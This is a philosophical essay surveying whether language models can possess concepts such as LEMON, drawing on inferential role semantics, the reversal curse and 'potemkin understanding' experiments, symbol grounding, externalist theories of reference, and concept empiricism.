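These experiments stem from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks either fail to recombine familiar parts systematically or succeed only by implementing a conventional symbol system. Millière and Buckner (2026) review later tests of this argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Standard networks of the kind used in language models are nearly perfect at putting a familiar word into a familiar sentence pattern. At first they failed almost completely at building patterns they had not seen, such as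 phrases nested more deeply than any in training ("the lemon in the bowl on the table in the kitchen"). Researchers later traced some of this failure to quirks in how the benchmark encoded its answers, and networks did significantly better without those quirks.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a network on many small invented languages so that it could learn a new one from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made some of the mistakes people typically make. Critics then showed that it failed on trivial variations, such as instructions that called for more repetitions than any it was trained on. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends on whether the network should be compared with an idealised symbol system or with actual people, who aren't perfectly systematic either. The human standard seems right for deciding who knows what a lemon is, since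 we don't conclude that people lack the concept when they get lost in a long enough sentence.

### Can text teach a concept's role?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models can learn the roles of concepts, and therefore much of their meaning, from text alone. They first question how much a word's meaning depends on the things it applies to. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps that existed only online, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. People recognise these as stamps even though nobody has considered all these cases in advance. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept depends on its place in a small theory, in which a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. So when credit cards became a way of paying, everyone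 knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

Piantadosi and Hill then argue that text contains evidence of these roles, because people used their concepts to write it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. They also mention a mathematical result that sometimes makes it possible to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. Text is a limited record of human thought, but the comparison shows that recovering the roles from it isn't absurd. Whether models do this in practice is, as Piantadosi and Hill say, an empirical question, and they took the success of models on tasks such as extending stories and answering factual questions as a promising partial answer.

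They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others. They also allow that machines with senses and the ability to act may come to understand language most richly.

Lemons are presumably a harder case for them than stamps. Whether something is a stamp depends largely on what people do with it, and people write about that. But a lemon is probably a lemon because of its biology, which would be the same if nobody had written about it.

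The other objections apply to any concept, and one of them is holism. If the meaning of LEMON is its place in a whole network of inferences, then a cook who learns that lemons are hybrids changes her concept of a lemon and every concept connected to it. No two thinkers would then mean quite the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill describe such changes as enrichment. "Water" already had a role before anyone knew about H2O, and chemistry added to it. That is sensible if similar roles are enough for sharing a concept. But then we have to specify how similar the roles must be and in which respects, which may be no easier than choosing the weights in a similarity space.

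Millière and Buckner regard another objection as the most critical. A network trained to predict text may have learned only correlations between words, such as that "curdle" tends to appear near "lemon juice" and "milk", whereas an inference is a step from a reason to a conclusion. Sellars had already described, and rejected, the view that much everyday reasoning consists of "activated associations which mimic inference". Inference differs from association partly because it is subject to standards. Someone who says that the cup holds lemon juice and then pours it into the milk for her guests' coffee has made a mistake by her own standards, and others can ask her to explain herself. It is unclear whether a language model can make a mistake in that sense.

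Experiments can test part of this objection. A thinker who has drawn an inference can usually reverse it where logic allows and apply it to new cases, while one who has only learned an association may not be able to do either.

### The reversal curse

Language models tested in 2023 were very bad at the first of these. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with thirty paraphrases of each. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When the training facts put the name first, the model's accuracy at giving the name from the description was zero, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Llama-1 models failed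 in the same way. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of a thousand celebrities, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored the fact, not an inability to reason. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" rewards a left-to-right model for predicting B after A, but never directly for predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on forward facts alone gives the model nothing it can use to answer the reverse question.

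Researchers soon found ways around the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals.

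A model may get better at answering reversed questions without connecting the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods on invented facts. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma-3 4B scored close to zero when asked the facts in reverse. When they hid parts of each fact and trained the model to restore them, it reached 45% on facts about invented celebrities. If they never hid the name that the reverse question asked for, accuracy fell to zero. The networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably stored two separate entries, though they note that their method could miss a more complicated link.

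Published tests of this kind have used fairly small or old models, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest models of 2026. But they do affect what we can conclude when a model performs well. People write both "lemons are sour" and "sour fruits include lemons", so a model could answer questions in either direction by learning these as two separate facts. To find out whether it has connected them, a tester needs a fact that appears in only one direction in the model's training data, and there are probably few such facts about lemons.

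### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of the second ability, applying what one knows to new cases. The test covers 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether given examples fit the concept, produce examples on request, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table gives the share of wrong answers for concepts the model had defined correctly.

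| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The classification figures here are plain error rates, so guessing would give 50%. Mancoridis and colleagues report figures twice as large because they scale them so that guessing scores 1. The column for producing examples is based on only 224 answers in total, so most of the differences it shows between models could be due to chance.

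Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend, for defining a concept correctly without being able to apply it. Their argument that this failure is distinctive to machines depends on a theory of why exams work. An exam can test only a tiny part of a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and get every poem wrong in the same way. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that nobody with any of the usual human misunderstandings could answer entirely correctly. A person who answers them all correctly therefore understands the concept, but a machine might do so and still be wrong elsewhere, because it might misunderstand in ways that people don't.

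Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for language models *only if* the models misunderstand concepts as people do. They prove only the weaker claim that the exams are valid *if* the models do so. Suppose that people ever make just two mistakes about lemons: counting limes as lemons, and refusing to count unripe green ones. Two questions are then enough to test a person. A machine whose only mistake is to count lemon-shaped soap as a lemon will pass. But a machine whose only mistake is to count both limes and oranges will fail the question about limes, even though no person counts both. Unfamiliar errors therefore spoil an exam only when its questions miss them, and one has to check each exam to see whether they do.

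The theory also assumes that people who can correctly define a concept understand it, which Mancoridis and colleagues don't test. Many students can recite the definition of an acid and still not know whether lemon juice is one. No people took the test, so we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining a concept and applying it is in machines. In reply to the worry that the tasks were too hard, they show examples of failures that people who understand the concept wouldn't make. But the relevant comparison is with people who can define the concept, and they may not understand it. When the entry test required some correct classifications as well as the definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence, though here too people might do no better.

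A system that correctly defines slant rhyme but then misjudges a quarter of the examples is not drawing the inferences that follow from its own definition. On an inferential role account, that counts against its having the concept, or at least against its having a firm grasp of it, regardless of how people would score on the same examples.

In a second experiment, which used no human standard, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether it was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude-3.5 about 31%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering, did so only about 2% of the time, so language models don't inevitably contradict themselves as often as the first two did. But a consistent model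 can still be wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 was on half of the editing questions.

Nobody appears to have published the same tests on 2026 models, but *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports related results. It compares recognising what a character in a story knows or believes with using that knowledge to predict or judge what the character does. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another, the differences were under nine percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at the applied questions. Prompts and other interventions closed part of the gap. Where they helped, the model presumably had the knowledge but wasn't using it, so the low score reflects performance more than competence.

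Newer models can also fail in the opposite direction. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports tests in which models were given subtly falsified definitions of technical terms. In 78 cases, two reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 approved a definition that lacked an essential element, although it had supplied that element in its own reasoning. It seems to have known what the term meant and filled the gap without marking it as an error. A tester who looked only at the verdict would have concluded that it didn't know the term. Since definitions can mislead a tester in either direction, it is safer to ask a model to use the term in several ways and check whether the results agree.

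### Where the inferences begin and end

Even if a future model passed every such test, using concepts as well as it defined them, Ned Block would still have asked for more. Piantadosi and Hill draw on his version of the theory, which, as Millière and Buckner point out, required a concept's role to run from sensory inputs through inference to behaviour. For example, seeing a yellow fruit leads someone to think that there's a lemon in the bowl, and that thought, together with a wish for lemonade, leads them to reach for it. A model that deals only in text has the inferences but, at least in any straightforward sense, neither the sensory inputs nor the behaviour. It is nearly the reverse of Brandom's parrot, which responds correctly to red things but can't infer anything from them.

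Not all inferentialists think that every concept needs both ends. Brandom recognises theoretical concepts, which are used only in inference, and most people's concept of an electron is probably one of these. A text-only model's LEMON might be another, but it is doubtful that all of a thinker's concepts could be theoretical. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even an inferentialist needs some interaction with the world to ground meanings, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat". Most people who reason about electrons can at least point to a lamp. In a text-only model, each inference from "lemon" leads only to more words, and correct inferences alone do not explain what makes any of those words about a fruit.

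## Must the idea be connected to the thing itself?

A pattern of inferences or similarities can fit more than one part of the world. Suppose we know only that a system treats A as next to B and B as next to C, but not A as next to C. The three could be yellow, orange and red, or Spain, France and Germany. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made the stronger point that almost any three things fit such a pattern. Even a shoe, the Moon and last Tuesday fit it, because we can define a relation by listing the pairs it holds between. The same is true of larger patterns, as long as the world contains enough things.

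Even if only real relations count, such as similarity in taste, something has to make the system's relation stand for similarity in taste and not for shared borders, and the pattern alone doesn't do that. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, conclude that matching structure helps to explain what a representation is about only in combination with other factors. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", which inferences alone may define.

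In the best-known illustration, from 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water". Yet an Earth speaker who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong. What the word refers to seems to depend partly on the stuff its speakers have been dealing with, even if they couldn't tell the two liquids apart.

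A lemon version of Putnam's thought experiment would be a planet where an unrelated tree bears fruit that looks, smells and tastes exactly like a lemon. Cooks there would reason as ours do, but about a different fruit. This intuition is perhaps weaker than Putnam's, because people often name things by their source and use, as Malt found with tea and swamp water.

### Going round the dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related problem for machines in 1990. His *symbol grounding problem* is how a machine's symbols could mean something in their own right, and not only to the people who read them. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, where looking up a word only leads to more Chinese words. (This differs from John Searle's Chinese Room, which is about understanding.) Harnad was thinking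 of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models work with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think they face the same problem, because the numbers seem to reflect only how words occur with other words.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Training text contains only the expressions, which they call form, so they conclude that a system trained on form alone can't learn meaning.

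Bender and Koller imagine two castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never come across a coconut, and probably doesn't know that the signals are about anything.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus's impersonation to fail if a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The prediction now looks wrong, but the argument about meaning doesn't depend on it, because an octopus that was never detected would still have had no contact with coconuts.

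Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses, so that a machine's symbol for lemons would be linked to stored sensory patterns that let the machine identify lemons. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this *sensorimotor grounding*. They distinguish it from *referential grounding*, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. They argue that an inner image of a lemon is itself a representation, so linking the word to the image doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a lemon. They make the same objection to grounding a word in other words, in a shared understanding between speakers or in a database of facts.

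They support this with their own thought experiment. Suppose that implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do, and that a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would connect "lemon" with sights, tastes and hand movements in great detail. But like a language model, it would still have learned from records of other people's dealings with lemons. It would have far more information than the language model, but that is a difference of degree. The thought experiment leaves open whether having only records cuts a system off from the things recorded. If it does cut the octopus off from coconuts, it cuts this network off too, and adding pictures to a model's training doesn't automatically solve the problem.

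### Elms, Peano and arthritis

Externalists think that a record can be enough of a connection. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that he associated the same things with both words. Still, if he had pointed to an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have been wrong, so his word "beech" referred to beeches. Putnam explained this by a division of labour in language, in which some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else defers to them.

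Saul Kripke argued similarly about names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). His argument from ignorance is that many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet they still refer to him. His argument from error is that people can refer to someone even when what they believe about that person is false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. If Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

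Kripke suggested that names work through chains of communication. Someone introduces a name, perhaps by pointing at a baby, and other people pick it up from one another. The name can also be introduced with a description, as in the example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) of naming the first person to buy the book "Alfred". Each later speaker must preserve the reference of the speaker before. Luke refers to Peano when he uses the name "Peano", regardless of what he believes, because the chain runs back to Peano through whoever wrote the sentence Luke read.

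Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts this. He had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers this kind of pain in the thigh. There his belief would have been true and would have involved a different concept, even though he is the same internally and only other people's use of the word differs.

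If Burge is right, whether a cook is thinking about lemons depends partly on other people and on the fruit they deal with.

### From Luke to language models

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out his sentence about Peano. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has, even though he has never met Peano either and has no accurate information about him. Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

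This gives them a reply to the argument from form. The strings in a language model's training text have histories, so they aren't bare forms. People who had bought, squeezed and grown lemons wrote much of the text about lemons. A model can't inspect that history, but Luke can't inspect the history of "Peano" either, and he still refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as a member of the speech community. They don't claim to have shown that the words do refer, but they think models such as ChatGPT look more like Luke than like the ants, because these models use language in fairly ordinary ways. If membership also requires drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree", models are well placed to meet that requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its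 words, refers to anything.

They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. He learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy can refer to things outside. The example shows that isolation needn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who seems to want to leave, and our willingness to say he can refer to things may depend on that. If so, the example tells us less about a system whose wants are in dispute.

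### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has adopted the name but not its reference. Kripke used this example to show that someone who picks up a name from another person must also intend to use it for the same thing as that person. It is unclear whether language models can have such intentions.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that the same expression can often express different concepts, so the speaker's intention has to settle which one is meant, and language models have no such intentions. "Lemon", for example, can mean a fruit or a car that keeps breaking down. A model usually continues sentences about either one appropriately, which shows that it is sensitive to the difference. A critic can reply that context only makes one reading more likely, while the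 speaker's intention determines what is meant.

Mandelkern and Linzen respond by asking how demanding the intention has to be. If Luke had to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, he would refer to Gödel. If speakers had to think explicitly about their speech community, young children couldn't refer to anything. That leaves an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have it.

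Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to do without intentions. Koch (2025) argues that the purpose of Kripke's requirement was to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Training already does this for a language model by making it reproduce existing patterns of use. Koch applies the argument to proper names and words for natural kinds, which would include "lemon". The argument handles the aardvark example well, since a model trained to continue human text has no general tendency to give old names to new things.

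Pepp (2025) drops the requirement. She concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough, because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and children use names competently before they could plausibly have intentions about reference. On her account, the aardvark's owner presumably breaks the chain by deciding to start a new use, and a speaker who makes no such decision continues the old one.

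Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare language models to libraries. On their view, *bibliotechnism*, a model's outputs inherit their meaning from text that people wrote. A photocopied recipe can refer to lemons without the photocopier intending anything. They also raise a difficulty for this view. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up a name for one of its parts, and the name can't have inherited that reference from earlier text. They suggest that the model has intentions if crediting it with them best explains its behaviour. Pepp proposes a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind.

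People already use "lemon" to refer to lemons, so a model doesn't need to invent a reference for the word. But if the word refers in a model's output only as it does in a photocopy, we learn almost nothing about the model from the fact that its output is about lemons. To find out whether the model has anything like the concept LEMON, we need to know whether any of its internal states are about lemons.

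### The frog that snaps at bees

Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to show a problem with the theory that an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it. Flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's nervous system, and that state makes the frog snap. Occasionally a bee causes it too. According to the theory, the state then represents flies or bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee hasn't made a mistake. The same applies to anything else that causes the state, so the theory can't account for error. Looking at how the frog uses the state doesn't solve the problem, because the frog snaps in both cases.

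Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske solve this by appealing to function. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, because pumping blood is why hearts evolved. Similarly, frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so its function is to indicate flies. When a bee sets it off, the frog has misrepresented the bee as a fly. Such errors can be common. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed predator.

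Critics, including Jerry Fodor, have objected that history doesn't determine what the function is. The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were both small dark moving things and food. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is wrong if its state represents flies or food, but right if it represents small dark moving things. Defenders of functional theories disagree about which description to choose. The same difficulty arises for language models, because facts about lemons and common sentences about lemons mostly coincide in training text.

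### A text predictor and a medical chatbot

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used a functional theory to argue that some text-only systems can share our concepts and others can't. He compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with a possible future chatbot that would diagnose patients through written conversation. His argument runs as follows:

1. To have the concept RASH, a system must be able to represent rashes, and to do so in a way that satisfies the Generality Constraint.
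2. A system represents rashes only if some of its states have the function of carrying information about rashes.
3. The functions of its states depend on the function of the whole system, because the states are there to help the system succeed.
4. GPT-3 has the function of continuing text in a likely way. For this it needs information about words, so it represents the word "rash" and not rashes.
5. The medical chatbot has the function of working out what is wrong with a patient and recommending what to do. It will tend to fail if it is wrong about the red patch on the patient's leg, so it probably represents such things.

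The chatbot would never have seen a rash or felt a headache. Butlin uses externalism to argue that this needn't matter. Suppose the chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo, and the user corrects the mistake. If the chatbot then changes how it uses the word, it is deferring to people who know better, as Putnam did with elms. It can also keep track of headaches by relying on what patients report, just as someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can rely on a friend who does.

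GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly in one trivia test, but Butlin argues that it could do this without representing facts about the world. For example, it could name the king before John by representing only that sentences saying John succeeded Richard I are common. Butlin prefers this explanation partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions. People repeat them too, however, so this is weak evidence.

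Another objection is that people can use GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world, such as diagnosis. Butlin replies that only the purposes that shaped a system count towards what it represents. A screwdriver doesn't acquire the function of opening paint tins just because someone opens one with it.

The fourth step looks the weakest. Millière and Buckner warn against a *redescription fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that because training rewarded a model for predicting words, that is all it does. Keeping track of what lemons are like may be a good way to predict what people write about them. Butlin can reply that information about words would have been enough for the task, but researchers have to study a trained network to find out whether it relies only on such information.

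### Can training on accuracy make the difference?

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that functions matter but think later training can supply the right ones. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected that state because the information helped the system succeed.

Some argue that text satisfies the information condition indirectly, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, yet they can think about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that if language models refer to things, they do so through human practice, which leaves patterns in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

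The selection condition is harder to meet. When a model learns to predict text, it succeeds by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If an author wrote "lemons are sweet", "sweet" is the right prediction. Further training changes what counts as success, because the people who rate the model's answers typically judge them partly by whether they are true.

Suppose a model is asked whether lemon juice curdles milk. Raters who know that it does will prefer "yes", so training will favour internal states that carry this information and help produce the right answer. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such states acquire a function that concerns the world, because the standard for success depends on what lemon juice really does. If the model later outputs "lemon juice leaves milk unchanged", it has misrepresented lemon juice, even if that sentence was likely.

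However, raters reward what they believe. A rater who has never heard of sweet lemons may mark down a true statement about them. One could therefore say that training selects states for tracking raters' opinions, which is the same problem as in the frog case. The appeal to truth seems more convincing when raters check answers against reliable sources, or when experimental results determine the score, than when raters go by what sounds right. For most everyday facts about lemons, raters' opinions match the truth, so it is hard to say which of the two training selected for.

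In a Brains Blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because those states improve its predictions. They also say that a model's representations may not match human concepts. The state closest to LEMON might track something people have no word for, but which helped the model predict text or earn rewards.

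A commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have representations, since they don't think representation requires a mind.

The arguments apply to different systems:

| Argument | Systems | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Language models that use language in ordinary ways, such as ChatGPT | Their words refer if they belong to the speech community |
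| Butlin | Models that have only learned to predict text, such as GPT-3 | They represent words, not things |
| Butlin | Chatbots whose tasks concern the world | They could share human concepts |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Language models trained further for accuracy | They can represent things in the world |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions | It doesn't represent things in the world |

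Butlin's case against GPT-3 doesn't directly apply to the chatbots most people use in 2026, because they have had further training. His case for the medical chatbot may well apply to them, to the extent that their developers trained them for tasks such as giving medical advice.

The verdict on CLIP is surprising, because CLIP has processed pictures of lemons and a text-only chatbot hasn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP's training rewarded it only for pairing pictures with the right captions, never for being right about lemons. They make a similar argument about SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model breaks down requests like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's success or failure never changed the language model, so the robot's body gave the model no new ability to refer to apples. Newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images,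 language and movements together. At least some of their internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that work, which makes these models better candidates for referring to things in the world.

### Referring without knowing

Even if all these arguments succeed, they don't show that a speaker who refers to something knows much about it, because externalists hold that reference requires little knowledge. Putnam could refer to elms without being able to tell one from a beech, and Luke could refer to Peano while having no accurate information about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this limit explicitly, pointing out that some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them.

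Reference still matters, because a system that couldn't think or talk about lemons couldn't know what they are. Reference also makes error possible. If a chatbot's word "lemon" refers to lemons, then "lemons grow underground" is a false claim about the fruit, and someone can correct it.

Putnam did think that to have learned a word such as "tiger", a person must know roughly what tigers are supposed to be like. Someone who used the word for snowballs wouldn't qualify. Today's language models easily meet this standard for "lemon", "elm" and "beech". They can explain that elm leaves are usually lopsided at the base and that beeches have smooth grey bark, which is more than Putnam claimed to know. But Putnam could have taken that description outside and used it to tell the trees apart.

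## Must one be able to perceive and handle the thing?

Unlike Putnam, who could go outside and look at an elm, a language model that deals only in text can't look at anything. Some philosophers and psychologists think this prevents it from knowing what an elm or a lemon is, even if its words refer to these things. On their view, a large part of knowing what a lemon is is being able to spot one, judge how hard to squeeze it and imagine the taste of the juice.

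### Thinking with the senses

*Concept empiricism* is the view that people build their concepts from perceptual material. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds a bold version, on which a concept is a simulation of a perceptual state. On his account, someone who thinks about lemons partly re-creates the brain activity she had when she saw, smelled and cut one. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a related view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002).

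Much of the evidence comes from brain activity. According to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, language about actions activates the motor cortex, and language about colour or movement activates visual areas. But much of this evidence is correlational, so the activity might help people understand the words, or it might just follow from understanding them, as a reader's mouth may water after she understands a description of lemon juice.

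Concept empiricists also have to explain knowledge of facts that can't be seen or tasted. A botanist knows that the lemon is a hybrid, and it is hard to say what perceptual state she would simulate when she thinks this. She might picture two trees and a bee, but the same picture would also fit the thought that bees visit trees.

### What a thing is for

The psychologist James Gibson thought animals perceive what they can do with things. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) he called these possibilities *affordances*. A lemon affords squeezing to an adult with a free hand, but not to a newborn or a wasp, so an affordance depends on the agent's body as well as on the object.

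Gibson also thought that an animal can perceive an affordance without classifying the object. A toddler can see that a lemon is good for throwing without knowing what it is. So perceiving affordances can't be sufficient for knowing what things are, though it may be necessary.

Martin Heidegger gave use a larger role in *Being and Time* (1927). A carpenter at work pays little attention to his hammer's colour or shape. He understands it as something for driving nails, which hold together a house, which shelters people. He notices its properties mainly when something goes wrong, such as when the hammer is too heavy for the job. Heidegger concluded that people first understand things through their own activities and purposes, and only later as objects with properties.

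Hubert Dreyfus turned this into an argument against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers then hoped to give programs everyday knowledge by writing it down as facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that people's familiarity with chairs depends on having a body that gets tired and bends in the right places, and on knowing their way around a world of tables, meals and guests, rather than consisting of facts about chairs. Without a body and needs, he thought, a program would have no way to tell which of its many facts mattered in a given situation.

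This view suits some objects better than others. Someone who doesn't know what people do with a lemon squeezer sees only a ribbed dome. A lemon has uses too, but it would still be a lemon if nobody had ever cooked with one.

Knowing what something is for is also different from being able to use it. Most airline passengers know what an aeroplane is but couldn't fly one, and some patients with brain damage can still name tools they can no longer use. A more plausible requirement is that a thinker has practical experience with some things and can then understand others by their relation to those.

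### Three claims about perception and action

People who say that concepts depend on the senses and the body may mean any of these:

- People learn concepts by perceiving and handling things.
- Perceptual and motor representations are part of the concepts people have.
- Nothing could have these concepts without perceiving or handling things.

None of these claims implies the next. Children may learn to add on their fingers and later add without them. Every human heart contains muscle, but an artificial heart can pump blood without any. Evidence about how people learn or what their brains do can support the claims about people, but showing that a machine must be built the same way requires a further argument.

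Only the claim that nothing could know what a thing is without being able to perceive and handle it would rule out a text-only model in principle. Even for human concepts, simulating perception or action might be necessary, helpful but not necessary, or irrelevant to what people know. A brain scan that shows the motor cortex responding to "squeeze" is compatible with all three.

### Plugging in and playing

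The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that perception and action contribute a great deal to human concepts but don't make up the whole of them. In *Concepts as plug & play devices*, Shea (2022) describes planning a dinner at a farmers' market. He pictures sea bass with squash and dislikes the idea, then considers roasting some fennel, and wonders whether it is too far to walk back to the bread stall. He got his answers by imagining the dishes and noticing how he reacted, not by recalling stored facts.

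Suppose a cook wonders whether lemon would improve a fish stew. On Shea's account, her thinking goes roughly like this:

1. She holds a few labels in working memory, such as LEMON and STEW. These are her concepts, and she can combine them as freely as words.
2. Each label gives her access to a store of information, some of it in the specialised systems that deal with sight, taste, movement, places and emotions.
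3. Those systems use the information to build an imagined situation that fits the whole thought. Lemon in a stew calls up a different image from lemon on a tree.
4. She lets the imagined situation develop, reacts to it, and forms a new thought, such as "I'll add the juice at the end".

The third step is harder than it looks, because the imagined situation has to reflect both which concepts are used and how they are combined. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts but call up different scenes. Shea only tentatively suggests how the brain does this.

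Shea models the whole process on how animals plan routes. Rats and people have *place cells*, brain cells that each become active at a particular location. As an animal explores, the cells for neighbouring places become linked. Later, the brain can activate these cells without the animal moving, compare possible routes and choose the shortest. He suggests that concepts let people do this with nearly all their specialised systems, not just the one for space.

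In one experiment, people had to predict when water would spill from a tipped glass. Those who reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Simulating the action apparently let them use information in their motor systems that they couldn't state or reason from. If this is typical, a cook may know a good deal about lemons that she couldn't write down for a language model to learn from.

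Specialised systems also have limits, which is why people need the labels. The brain's map of places can represent that one stall is near another, but not that its rent is higher. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) argues that a label lets people think about a relation, such as being someone's mother, without picturing a particular mother and child, and so compare it with other relations.

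In the terms introduced earlier, Shea's label is the concept, and the information it gives access to is roughly the conception. So a thinker with no sensory information about lemons, such as a language model, might still have the concept, but with an unusual conception of them. But Shea also says that a label counts as the same concept from one day to the next because it is connected to the same lasting store of information. A machine would therefore need a store of some kind, and it remains open whether any of the information in it has to be sensory.

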